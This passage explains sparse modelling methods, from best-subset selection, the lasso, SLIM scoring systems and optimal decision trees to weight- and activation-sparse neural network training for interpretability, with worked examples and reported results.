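Engineers who design their own measurements can often meet such a condition, but a hospital rarely can. If two columns of length 1 have correlation $r$, giving them coefficients 1 and −1 yields $\|Xw\|_2^2 = 2 - 2r$, while $\|w\|_2^2 = 2$. Hence $\delta_2$ is at least $r$, so one pair of variables with a correlation of 0.6 violates the 0.577 condition.

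A weaker guarantee covers more general losses. As *Between hard and soft thresholding* (2018) explains, Jain and colleagues proved in 2014 that iterative hard thresholding with a limit of $k$ reaches a loss at least as low as that of the best model with a stricter limit $k' < k$. For example, a hospital that allows 20 coefficients might be guaranteed only to do at least as well as the best model with five. The result does not imply that the algorithm finds the right variables.

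### Stepwise and exact subset selection

Forward stepwise selection, which dates from the 1960s, starts with no variables and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. Because it adds variables one at a time and never removes one, it can miss a pair of variables that are informative only together.

Exact best-subset selection finds the $k$ variables that give a linear model the lowest squared error. The problem is NP-hard, and for many years statisticians considered it impractical to solve with more than 30 or 40 variables. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder restated it as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each variable has a yes-or-no unknown that determines whether its coefficient may be nonzero. Commercial solvers split the problem into cases according to these unknowns and compute a lower bound on the squared error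 in each case. They discard a case if its bound is higher than the error of the best model found so far.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, tested this approach with the Gurobi solver. With 500 cases and 100 variables, one run found the best set of eight variables from 186 billion candidates in about three minutes, but most problems of this size took an hour or more. Mazumder told them that the solver often finds the best model within three minutes and spends the remaining time proving that nothing better exists. Singh and Sun (2025), in *Solving the Best Subset Selection Problem via Suboptimal Algorithms*, still describe exact methods as potentially impractical with thousands of variables.

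### Which method predicts best at low and high noise

Bertsimas and colleagues found that best-subset selection consistently predicted better than stepwise selection and the lasso. Hastie and colleagues, who include the inventor of the lasso, suspected that this result depended on data with unusually little noise. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. A perfect model explains a fraction SNR/(1+SNR) of the total variance.

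The 2016 simulations used signal-to-noise ratios from about 2 to 10, so a perfect model would have explained 67% to 91% of the variance. Hastie and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, 50% is rare for noisy observational data and 20% may be more typical, so they tried ratios from 0.05 to 6. They tuned every method on a separate validation set and limited the Gurobi solver to three minutes for each number of variables. The table shows the average time to compute a full range of models and the crossover, which is the ratio above which best-subset selection predicted better than the lasso. The two numerical crossovers come from simulations with moderately correlated inputs.

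| Cases | Variables | Best subset | Stepwise | Lasso | Crossover (SNR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 s | 0.006 s | 0.002 s | 1.22 |
| 500 | 100 | 120 min | 0.8 s | 0.009 s | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 126 min | 0.1 s | 0.011 s | often none up to 6 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 144 min | 0.3 s | 0.019 s | often none up to 6 |

A ratio of 1.22 means that a perfect model explains 55% of the variance, and 0.42 means 30%. The lasso was more accurate than best-subset selection below the crossover and less accurate above it. Stronger correlation between variables usually moved the crossover higher. Stepwise selection performed about as well as best-subset selection throughout, with a tiny fraction of the computation. It had done poorly in the 2016 study because that study used a different criterion to choose the number of variables.

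When data are noisy, the largest least-squares coefficients are large partly by luck. Best-subset selection picks these and keeps them at full size, whereas the lasso shrinks them, which corrects some of the exaggeration. When there is little noise, there is little exaggeration to correct, and shrinkage only adds bias.

The relaxed lasso did as well as or better than the other methods in nearly all cases, because the validation set could determine how much shrinkage to undo. It also used about as few variables as best-subset selection except at low signal-to-noise ratios, while the ordinary lasso used many more. Like the relaxed lasso, the method in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu, 2017) separates the choice of variables from the amount of shrinkage. It adds a shrinkage penalty to best-subset selection, which otherwise predicts worse than the lasso and ridge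 regression when the signal is weak. The penalty largely corrects this, and the resulting models were generally much sparser than the best lasso and ridge models.

The case against exact search is open to two objections. First, three minutes may have been too little time with 1,000 variables, where Gurobi proved on average fewer than two of the 50 models optimal. Second, Hastie and colleagues measured prediction, not whether a method found the right variables. *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor* (2026), on deciding how much stock to order, did measure this. When ten variables were relevant and models were limited to ten, exact algorithms selected the fewest wrong variables, especially with many variables and few cases, and a greedy algorithm generally beat the lasso. But the study's data, with an SNR of 10, were far cleaner than most medical data. In simulations with 75 cases,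 *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* (2025) found best-subset selection ahead only at very high SNRs.

On this evidence, the relaxed lasso is a sensible default for a hospital with noisy outcomes. However, these simulations all used numerical outcomes, whereas readmission is yes-or-no.

### SLIM: an integer programme for scoring systems

SLIM, whose generalisation bound rests on counting scoring systems, searches for the best system with an integer programme. Code the outcomes as $y_i = 1$ or $-1$, and let $w$ hold the points. Leaving out the tiny penalty that removes common factors, Ustun and Rudin solve

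$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \psi_i + C_0\sum_j \alpha_j \\
\text{subject to}\quad & M_i\,\psi_i \ge \gamma - y_i\, w^\top x_i, \\
& -10\,\alpha_j \le w_j \le 10\,\alpha_j, \\
& w_j \in \{-10, \dots, 10\}, \quad \psi_i, \alpha_j \in \{0, 1\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The unknown $\psi_i$ is 1 if the system misclassifies patient $i$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and a patient who was readmitted gets a total of −3, the right-hand side of the first constraint is 3.1, so $\psi_i$ must be 1. If the total is 3, the right-hand side is −2.9, and the minimisation sets $\psi_i$ to 0. The constant $M_i$ only has to be large enough that setting $\psi_i$ to 1 always satisfies the constraint. Similarly, $\alpha_j = 0$ forces $w_j$ to be zero, so the second sum counts the variables in use. The programme therefore minimises the actual number of errors and variables, whereas the lasso uses smoother substitutes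 for both.

Users can add their own requirements as further constraints. Doctors at the Massachusetts General Hospital wanted a screening tool for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They allowed at most five variables and a false positive rate of at most 20%, and no known risk factor could lower the score. From 1,922 patient records with 33 yes-or-no variables, one hour of computing produced this system:

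| Condition | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Age 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |
| **Predict sleep apnoea if the total exceeds** | **1** |

Ustun and Rudin compared it with eight other methods by ten-fold cross-validation. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sleep apnoea that a model detects.

| Method | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Size of final model |
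| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SLIM | 61.4% | 20.9% | 5 |
| Lasso | 29.3% | 8.6% | 3 |
| Elastic net | 44.2% | 18.8% | 3 |
| Ridge | 66.0% | 20.6% | 30 |
| Linear support vector machine | 62.7% | 19.8% | 31 |
| Support vector machine with curved boundaries | 64.3% | 20.8% | 33 |
| CART decision tree | 93.0% | 70.4% | 8 leaves |

Only SLIM, the lasso and the elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties, met all the doctors' requirements. The gap between SLIM and the lasso in the table is partly due to the lasso's much lower false positive rate. But SLIM also had higher sensitivity at every false positive rate in the comparison, and the lasso needed at least eight variables to match it. The five-variable system's sensitivity was about 5 points lower than that of ridge regression on 30 variables.

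The lasso's coefficients in this comparison were small (0.13, 0.12 and −0.26), as one would expect from a penalty strong enough to leave so few variables. Ustun and Rudin did not test a relaxed lasso, so their results do not separate the benefits of exact search from those of avoiding shrinkage.

SLIM's advantage over the lasso varied across public datasets. Both identified poisonous mushrooms without error, but SLIM used 7 coefficients and the lasso used 21. In detecting spam, SLIM had an error of 6.3% with 34 coefficients, while the lasso had an error of 10.0% with 28. The lasso was more accurate on some medical datasets when the models were large, probably because SLIM's whole-number points reduced its accuracy at that size.

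The apnoea score also shows that people can misread even a five-line model. The doctors' verbal summary predicts apnoea for a woman only if she has a body mass index of at least 40 and is either hypertensive or at least 60 years old. But a 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a normal weight scores $4 + 4 - 6 = 2$, so the model predicts apnoea for her as well.

### FasterRisk

SLIM gives a yes-or-no answer, but many doctors want a probability. RiskSLIM, a related method, provides one by minimising the logistic loss over whole-number points, again with a solver. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes per model. It finished on a small mammography dataset but ran out of time for models with more than one variable on credit data and more than two on criminal records.

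A quick alternative is to round the lasso's coefficients to integers. Liu and colleagues give the example of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Shrinkage has already distorted these coefficients, and rounding removes three of the six variables.

FasterRisk avoids both problems in three steps:

1. It builds up a sparse logistic regression one variable at a time, keeping the ten best partial models at each stage instead of only one. There is no lasso penalty, so there is no shrinkage bias from it.
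2. It swaps single variables in the resulting model for others and keeps every new model whose loss is within a chosen margin.
3. It multiplies each model's coefficients by up to 20 different constants, rounds them one at a time so as to keep the loss low, and retains the best result.

Multiplying the example's coefficients by 3 before ordinary rounding gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which preserves much more of the original pattern. The hospital must then divide the score by 3 before converting it to a probability, but it can do this once, in a printed table of scores and risks.

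FasterRisk finishes within minutes and ranked patients better than RiskSLIM in the experiments, even when RiskSLIM had an hour. Liu and colleagues attribute the better ranking to the multipliers, which enlarge the class of probability models while keeping the points between −5 and 5. An exact solver that runs to completion proves that its model is the best in the class, whereas FasterRisk's theorem only bounds the loss added by rounding.

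### Optimal decision trees

CART is the standard greedy program for building decision trees. Searching all possible trees instead is hard even for small problems. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) points out that 20 yes-or-no variables give about $8.4 \times 10^{18}$ trees of depth up to four.

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, made exact search practical for some real datasets with a method called branch and bound. For a tree $T$ with $L(T)$ leaves, they minimise

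$$\hat R(T) + \lambda\,L(T).$$

With 5,000 patients and $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf must correct at least 50 errors to pay for itself.

The program grows trees from the top and marks some leaves as finished. Any larger tree that keeps those leaves also keeps their errors, so its cost is at least

$$\text{error from finished leaves} + \lambda \times \text{present number of leaves}.$$

Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per leaf, and the best tree so far has five leaves and an error of 13%, for an objective value of 0.18. A partial tree has three leaves. Two are finished, and together they misclassify 14.5% of all patients. The lower bound is $0.145 + 0.03 = 0.175$, which is too low to discard the tree's descendants. But every descendant splits the third leaf, which adds at least one leaf and raises the bound to at least 0.185. The program can therefore discard all the descendants without examining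 any.

Other bounds narrow the search further. A tree with more than 18 leaves would have an objective value above 0.18 even if it made no errors. An optimal tree cannot contain a question that fewer than 100 patients reach, because each of the question's two leaves must correctly classify at least 50. If two patients have identical records but different outcomes, every tree misclassifies at least one of them, so the program can add that error to the bound. Hu and colleagues found that the identical-records bound and the one-leaf lookahead bound saved the most work, cutting the time to reach the optimum at least a hundredfold.

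*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) introduced the successor, GOSDT. Asking about heart failure and then diabetes leads to the same group of patients as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT solves the problem for that group once and stores the answer for reuse. It also keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best objective value for each group. It drops a split before solving either half if the lower bounds for the two halves add up to more than the upper bounds for the halves of another split. If a user stops the program early, it reports how far the current tree could be from the optimum.

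These methods work best with few variables. Rudin and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables within about ten minutes. Each numerical variable can add many yes-or-no variables, one for each possible cut-off. A common shortcut considers only cut-offs between neighbouring cases with different outcomes, but Lin and colleagues give an example where it lowers the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. Another shortcut uses guesses from a more complex model. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reports that GOSDT with guesses from boosted trees was faster than a commercial tree optimiser on two datasets and had similar test accuracy.

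Optimal trees are usually only slightly more accurate than greedy ones. Hu and colleagues found that CART's trees were often optimal or close to it on the training data. Their optimal tree for predicting re-arrest within two years was right for only 66.9% of people, so exact search does not help much when the outcome is hard to predict. In two later studies, the average gap between greedy and optimal trees was 1 to 2 percentage points, though one found gaps of up to 10 on some datasets. Exact search can also make a tree smaller. On Monk 2, an artificial test problem, CART's tree had 16 leaves and GOSDT's had nine.

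### Nearly optimal trees in seconds

Greedy search fails most clearly when variables matter only in combination. Suppose patients return exactly when they have one of two conditions but not both, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict who returns, so a greedy program does not favour asking about either one first. A program that looks two questions ahead finds a tree that classifies every patient correctly.

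Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025) found in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* that good trees differ from greedy ones mainly near the root. Their program SPLIT therefore searches all combinations of questions down to a chosen depth and completes each candidate greedily below that depth. After choosing the top of the tree, it replaces the greedy lower parts with optimal ones. They prove that for some distributions SPLIT is almost perfectly accurate while greedy search does hardly better than guessing.

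A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one question ahead. It tries each possible first question, completes the rest of the tree greedily, fixes the question that gives the best result and repeats this in both branches. For $m$ cases, $d$ variables and depth $D$, its running time grows as $m d^2 D^2$. For the hospital's 5,000 cases and 1,000 variables at depth five, that is about $1.3 \times 10^{11}$ basic steps, leaving out constants. An exact search could have to consider up to $(2d)^D$, or $3 \times 10^{16}$, separate groups of patients.

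On Washington bicycle rental data, with trees of depth five, GOSDT took around 1,000 seconds, SPLIT about ten and LicketySPLIT about one. All three had similar test loss, counting both errors and the penalty on leaves. When the penalty was high enough to leave only very small trees, all three finished in about a second, and SPLIT could be slower than GOSDT. Users who want a very small tree may therefore not need the approximate methods.

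### When the selected variables change

Sparse methods can choose different variables after a small change in the data. In the example with four coefficients, suppose a few new patients change the third from −0.8 to −1.25. The best model with two variables switches from $(3.0, 1.2, 0, 0)$ to $(3.0, 0, -1.25, 0)$, dropping the second variable although its own coefficient has not changed. With $\lambda = 1$, the lasso moves from $(2.0, 0.2, 0, 0)$ to $(2.0, 0.2, -0.25, 0)$, a much smaller change.

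Hastie and colleagues explain that the difference arises because, at a fixed penalty, the lasso's predictions for the patients in the data change continuously with their outcomes, while those of best-subset and stepwise selection jump when a different set of variables is selected. The lasso's selected variables can still change, as its new third variable shows. Ustun and Rudin also note that the lasso is guaranteed to recover the correct variables only under restrictive conditions that real data rarely meet.

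Correlated variables make the problem worse. If two columns are identical, the lasso can split a coefficient between them in any proportion without changing the objective, so the data do not determine which one appears in the model. As a rough illustration, suppose a true model has ten variables, each with a near-duplicate, and the method is equally likely to select either variable in a pair. If the ten choices are independent, two hospitals with the same kind of patients will select the same ten variables about once in a thousand times. Their models may still predict equally well.

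Real datasets show the same pattern. On the same mammography data, FasterRisk found two five-line scores for breast cancer that share four lines. The fifth line is an oval lesion shape in one score and an age of at least 45 in the other. The two scores ranked patients in the test data almost equally well, at 0.853 and 0.859, where 1 is perfect.

Trees have the same problem on a larger scale. On one artificial dataset, *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) counted 6,573 nearly optimal trees, which made only 1,373 different sets of predictions. Many of the trees are therefore different explanations of identical predictions, and the data give no basis for choosing between them.

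One response is to examine all the good models instead of only the best one. Heile and colleagues' program PRAXIS approximates the set of nearly optimal trees, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of trees it finds. It regularly recovered almost all of the set, using far less time and memory than earlier programs. Babbar and colleagues used a similar approximation to measure how important each variable is across many good trees. On the bicycle data, this took 194 seconds instead of 14,330 and gave nearly identical results. A variable that matters in almost every good tree is a safer basis for interpretation than one that appears in the best tree, although its importance for prediction doesn't show that it causes the outcome.

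Doctors can also choose the model in the collection that makes most sense to them. The generalisation bound for scoring systems or small trees still holds for the model they choose, provided the hospital fixed the limits on size and points before seeing the data.

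## Enforcing sparsity while training neural networks

The solvers that find optimal scoring systems and small trees do not scale to neural networks. If the first layer of the hospital's network has 100,000 weights and may keep 1,000 of them, there are about $10^{2430}$ possible supports. Engineers instead train networks by gradient descent. The algorithm computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. To make a network sparse, engineers must add a limit or a penalty on nonzero weights to this procedure.

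### Why a count has no useful gradient

Suppose the training objective is the loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero weight. Changing a weight from 0.30 to 0.29 leaves its penalty at $\lambda$, so the slope of the penalty is zero there, as it is at every other nonzero value. At zero, the penalty jumps and has no slope. The penalty therefore has no effect on gradient descent, however large $\lambda$ is.

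The L1 penalty has a slope that pushes each weight towards zero. But it pushes large weights as hard as small ones, so it causes the same shrinkage bias here as in the lasso.

### Random gates

Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, avoid this shrinkage by writing each weight as a free value times a gate, $w_j = \tilde w_j z_j$. If gate $j$ is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $\pi_j$ and 0 otherwise, the expected number of nonzero weights is

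$$\mathbb E\,\|w\|_0 = \sum_j \pi_j,$$

which has a slope with respect to every $\pi_j$. The loss is now the difficult part. Each toss gives 0 or 1, so the loss on a given toss does not change smoothly with $\pi_j$.

Their solution is a gate that can take values between 0 and 1 but often equals 0 or 1 exactly. The algorithm draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + \ln\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big),$$

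where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The parameter $\alpha$ belongs to one gate and changes during training, while $\beta$ is a constant. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, some draws give:

| u | s | Gate z |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.155 | 0.086 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 1 |

Between the two extremes, $z$ changes smoothly with $\alpha$, so the loss has a gradient. The penalty also has a gradient, because the probability that the gate is nonzero is $\sigma(\ln\alpha + \beta\ln 11)$, or 77% in this example. After training, a fixed formula replaces the random draw and removes every weight whose $\alpha$ is at most 1/11.

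This method only penalises connections, so the designer cannot set their number in advance. When Gao and colleagues tried it on a small language-modelling task, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. They prevented this by no longer rewarding sparsity beyond a set level. At every sparsity level, the gates still gave a slightly higher loss than keeping only the largest weights.

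### Dropping and regrowing connections

Other methods fix the number of connections from the start. The simplest picks a random support and trains only those weights, but this usually works badly. Sparse Evolutionary Training (SET), which Mocanu and colleagues published in 2018, changes the support at regular intervals by removing the smallest weights and adding the same number of connections at random.

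Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, choose the new connections by their gradients. A missing connection is a weight equal to zero, and the loss has a slope there too. If the slope is −0.8, raising the weight to 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.008. Their algorithm, RigL, works as follows:

1. Start with a random sparse network and train its connections for 100 steps.
2. Remove the smallest weights in each layer, 30% at first and fewer later on.
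3. Compute the gradient for every possible connection, and add as many connections as were removed where the gradient is largest. The new weights start at zero.
4. Repeat until about three quarters of the way through training, then keep the support fixed.

RigL computes the full gradient only occasionally, when it changes which weights are nonzero, so most of the training computation depends on the number of nonzero weights. This holds only if the interval between changes exceeds $1/(1-s)$ steps, where $s$ is the fraction of weights that are zero. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the interval must exceed 1,000 steps.

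Evci and colleagues tested RigL on ResNet-50, an image classifier that gets 76.8% of photographs right with all its weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of sparse versions. Pruning here starts from a dense network and gradually removes weights during training.

| Method | 20% of weights nonzero | 10% of weights nonzero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed random support | 70.6 | 65.8 |
| Dense network with about as many weights | 72.1 | 68.9 |
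| SET | 72.9 | 69.6 |
| RigL | 74.6 | 72.0 |
| Pruning | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| Pruning, 1.5 times the steps | 76.5 | 75.2 |
| RigL, 5 times the steps | 76.6 | 75.7 |

A sparse network beat a dense one of the same size when the positions of its nonzero weights were well chosen, but did worse when they were random. With the usual number of training steps, RigL was less accurate than pruning. It caught up when trained for longer, which at 10% of the weights took about half the arithmetic of training the full dense network once.

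Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, applied the SET rule to language models, with between half and one sixteenth of the weights nonzero. They studied repeated training on the same text, which helps less with each pass. According to the formula they fitted to 500 training runs, 16 passes over a text help a dense model as much as one pass over about 5.3 times as much fresh text. For a model with half its weights at zero, the figure is 7.1. For a fixed amount of text, a sparsity of about 50% gave the lowest loss.

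### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, wanted far sparser networks than these. Their method resembles iterative hard thresholding for linear models, which takes a step downhill and then sets all but the largest coefficients to zero. For the step they use AdamW, a common form of gradient descent that relies on running averages of past gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly. Each training step has four parts:

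1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every weight, including those that are zero.
2. Update all the weights with AdamW.
3. Look up the share of nonzero weights that the schedule allows at this step. It falls steadily from 100% to the target over the first half of training, or over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models.
4. In each weight matrix, keep that share of the entries, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero.

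In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights remains at the end of training. In the last part of training, the procedure keeps any weight whose removal would leave a neuron with fewer than four connections. This procedure sets a hard limit, unlike the gates, but the guarantees for iterative hard thresholding do not apply because they require a much simpler loss than that of a deep network.

To see how the zeroing works, take a matrix with a single row of four weights, and suppose the schedule now allows two nonzeros:

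| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| AdamW update | −0.02 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| After the update | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| After zeroing | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0 | 0 |

The third weight has lost its update and starts the next step from zero again. In ordinary training, twelve such updates would add up to 0.48, past the present size of the second weight, but here each update is erased before the next. The third weight can return only if a single update makes it larger in magnitude than the smallest surviving weight, for example if the second weight had shrunk to −0.03. AdamW's running averages are not reset, so a persistent gradient can make the updates somewhat larger, up to a limit. RigL avoids this problem by training each new connection for 100 steps before comparing its magnitude with the others.

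Gradually lowering the limit on nonzero weights also helps. While the limit is still three, the third-largest weight can grow and perhaps overtake the second-largest before the limit falls to two. Gao and colleagues found that a long, gradual reduction helped substantially, but only if they raised the learning rate (the scale of the updates) as the network became sparser. They believe their method could explore different sets of nonzero weights more efficiently.

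Gao and colleagues trained transformers on computer-generated Python code. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Their models typically had eight layers and 2,048 numbers, or channels, per token. Because the researchers limited only the number of nonzero weights, they could widen a network without increasing that number.

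Gao and colleagues also limit activations, though only mildly. At several points in each layer, the network keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. None of the limits apply to one component, a table that adjusts the prediction of the next token according to the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, this table has about 4.2 million entries. They leave it dense because each entry is easy to interpret, and because the sparse weights then do not have to store such simple statistics.

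### Keeping only the largest activations

An earlier way to make fewer neurons active was the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. It multiplies each neuron's input by a fraction that is larger when the input is large relative to the other neurons' inputs. For two neurons with inputs 3 and 1, the outputs are 2.64 and 0.12. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the weak outputs still carried a mixture of many concepts, and that a later rescaling step could amplify them. Rescaling cannot amplify an output of exactly zero.

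Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, enforce exact zeros in the feedforward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. For a residual-stream vector $x$, such a layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\big).$$

Multiplying $x$ by $V_{\text{in}}$ gives one number per neuron. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $K$ largest. Column $i$ of $V_{\text{out}}$ is the vector $v_i$ that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream when it is active. Suppose there are four neurons, $K = 2$, and the numbers are 1.5, −0.7, 0.4 and 2.1. The output is then

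$$1.5\,v_1 + 2.1\,v_4.$$

Training can use gradient descent without gates or penalties, because the output varies smoothly with the weights as long as the same neurons win. Only the weights of neurons 1 and 4 receive a gradient for this token. Other tokens activate other neurons, but a neuron that never wins receives no gradient and stays "dead". Korznikov and colleagues therefore check every 1,000 steps for neurons that are active on fewer than about 5 tokens in a million, and restart them with random weights.

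They trained 35 small models on short children's stories. Each had five layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The number of neurons per feedforward layer was $256M$, with seven values of $M$ from 1 to 64, and $K$ was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They then fitted a formula for the loss on new stories:

$$L(M, K) = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}.$$

Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by a factor of $8^{0.015}$, or about 3%. To cancel this, $M$ has to grow by a factor of

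$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3.$$

So a layer with eight active neurons needs about 2.3 times the width of a layer with 64 to reach the same loss.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that very sparse transformers may not need to give up performance, but the formula is a rough guide. Combining the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents gives factors between 1.9 and 3.0. For their main model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, but the actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half as large as the effect of changing $K$ from 64 to 8.

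The factor of 2.3 also compares two sparse models. The dense model that matched the main model's loss had $M = 4$, so reaching that loss with only eight active neurons per layer required layers eight times as wide. All 35 models used the same random seed, and nobody has yet tested the formula on larger models or more varied text.

### What weight and activation sparsity restrict

In the main Sparse Transformer, only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer are active for any one token, so someone explaining a single prediction can ignore nearly all of them. But each neuron still reads from all 256 channels and writes to all 256, so tracing its connections means looking at 512 weights. Whether it is active also depends on the other 8,191 neurons, because only eight can be active at once.

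Weight sparsity limits the number of connections in a network. If a neuron has only four incoming weights, a reader can trace its input to the same four channels for any text. The neuron may still be active on a large share of tokens, and its activity may not match any simple concept.

The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* uses "circuit sparsity" to mean that most features have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees this if the features are the neurons and channels themselves. It also removes interference weights, which connect features but serve no useful purpose. Activation sparsity doesn't guarantee circuit sparsity, because two rarely active neurons can still have a strong connection.

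Only weight sparsity reduces the number of free parameters. The Sparse Transformer even has eight times as many feedforward weights as the dense model with the same loss.

Activation sparsity is much easier to obtain in large models than weight sparsity. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a mild L1 penalty on the activations of the feedforward layers, which made more than 99% of them zero with a negligible effect on performance. With specially written software, models with billions of parameters ran up to about 20% faster. This speedup is small given how many activations were zero, but the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues need much more compute than dense ones.

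### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Most people who want to understand a language model already have a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a weight-sparse model to imitate a dense model layer by layer. They connected the two models with bridges, one before each attention or feedforward block. Each bridge has an encoder that maps the dense model's residual stream to the sparse model's, and a decoder that maps in the other direction.

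The sparse model and the bridges train together on the sum of four losses:

- the usual loss for predicting the next token;
- the error of the bridges in translating activations in both directions;
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the early blocks are dense and the later ones sparse;
- the same difference when the early blocks are sparse and the later ones dense.

The last two losses matter because a sparse model could make the same predictions as the dense one through different intermediate computations. For sparse blocks to replace dense ones from any point, each stage has to produce information that the next block can use. Eight blocks give $2^8 = 256$ ways to mix dense and sparse ones, and training on all of them would take too much compute, so the losses include only mixtures that switch once.

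The researchers tested the bridges by changing one channel of the sparse model and translating the change into the dense model. In the first test, the channel encoded whether a string in the code had opened with a single or a double quotation mark. Changing it from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

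Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. The tests show that the translated direction influences the dense model's output, but not that the dense model computes its answer by the same steps as the sparse one. Bridges also save little computation, because someone still has to train the sparse model. Gao and colleagues suggest limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important kind of text, such as text involving deception or refusal.

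### Splitting dense weights into sparse factors

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) approximates a dense weight matrix $W$ of a trained model by the product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. This can work because a product of sparse matrices may be dense. For example, some $16 \times 16$ matrices with no zeros are exact products of two matrices with four nonzeros in every row, so the two factors together have 128 nonzero entries instead of 256.

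The method inserts a set of intermediate units between the inputs and outputs of $W$. Unit $i$ reads from the few inputs where column $i$ of $A$ is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where row $i$ of $B$ is nonzero. To find the factors, the researchers solve

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb E_h\,\|hW - hAB\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0 + \|B\|_0 \le b,$$

where $h$ is an input that the matrix receives when the model processes ordinary text, and $b$ is the total number of nonzeros allowed. Using real inputs concentrates the accuracy where the model needs it. A variant without any text treats all input directions as equally important.

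The problem is NP-hard, so it is solved approximately with an existing method from model compression. The method alternates between improving $A$ with $B$ fixed and improving $B$ with $A$ fixed. Each round uses least squares and keeps only the largest entries. At the end, the method freezes $A$ and the positions of the nonzero entries in $B$, then refits the values of those entries.

Replacing a single matrix this way preserved the model's predictions as well as rival methods that train a separate sparse network, with less than 1% of the data. The largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one of its matrices. Errors accumulate when many matrices are replaced. In the much smaller GPT-2, they replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices, then trained the nonzero values further on the usual next-token loss, keeping their positions fixed.

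The sparse factors approximate the dense model, so an explanation of them may miss something that the dense model does. Their activations can also still be dense.

Training can also make only the attention patterns sparse and leave the weights dense. These patterns determine which earlier tokens a model uses when it processes the current one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes how to do this by further training an existing model. Barez and colleagues report that the adapted models perform almost as well as before.

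### The cost of weight sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. One reason is dead neurons, which use computation without contributing anything. Requiring each neuron to keep at least four connections reduces the number of dead neurons, but many remain.

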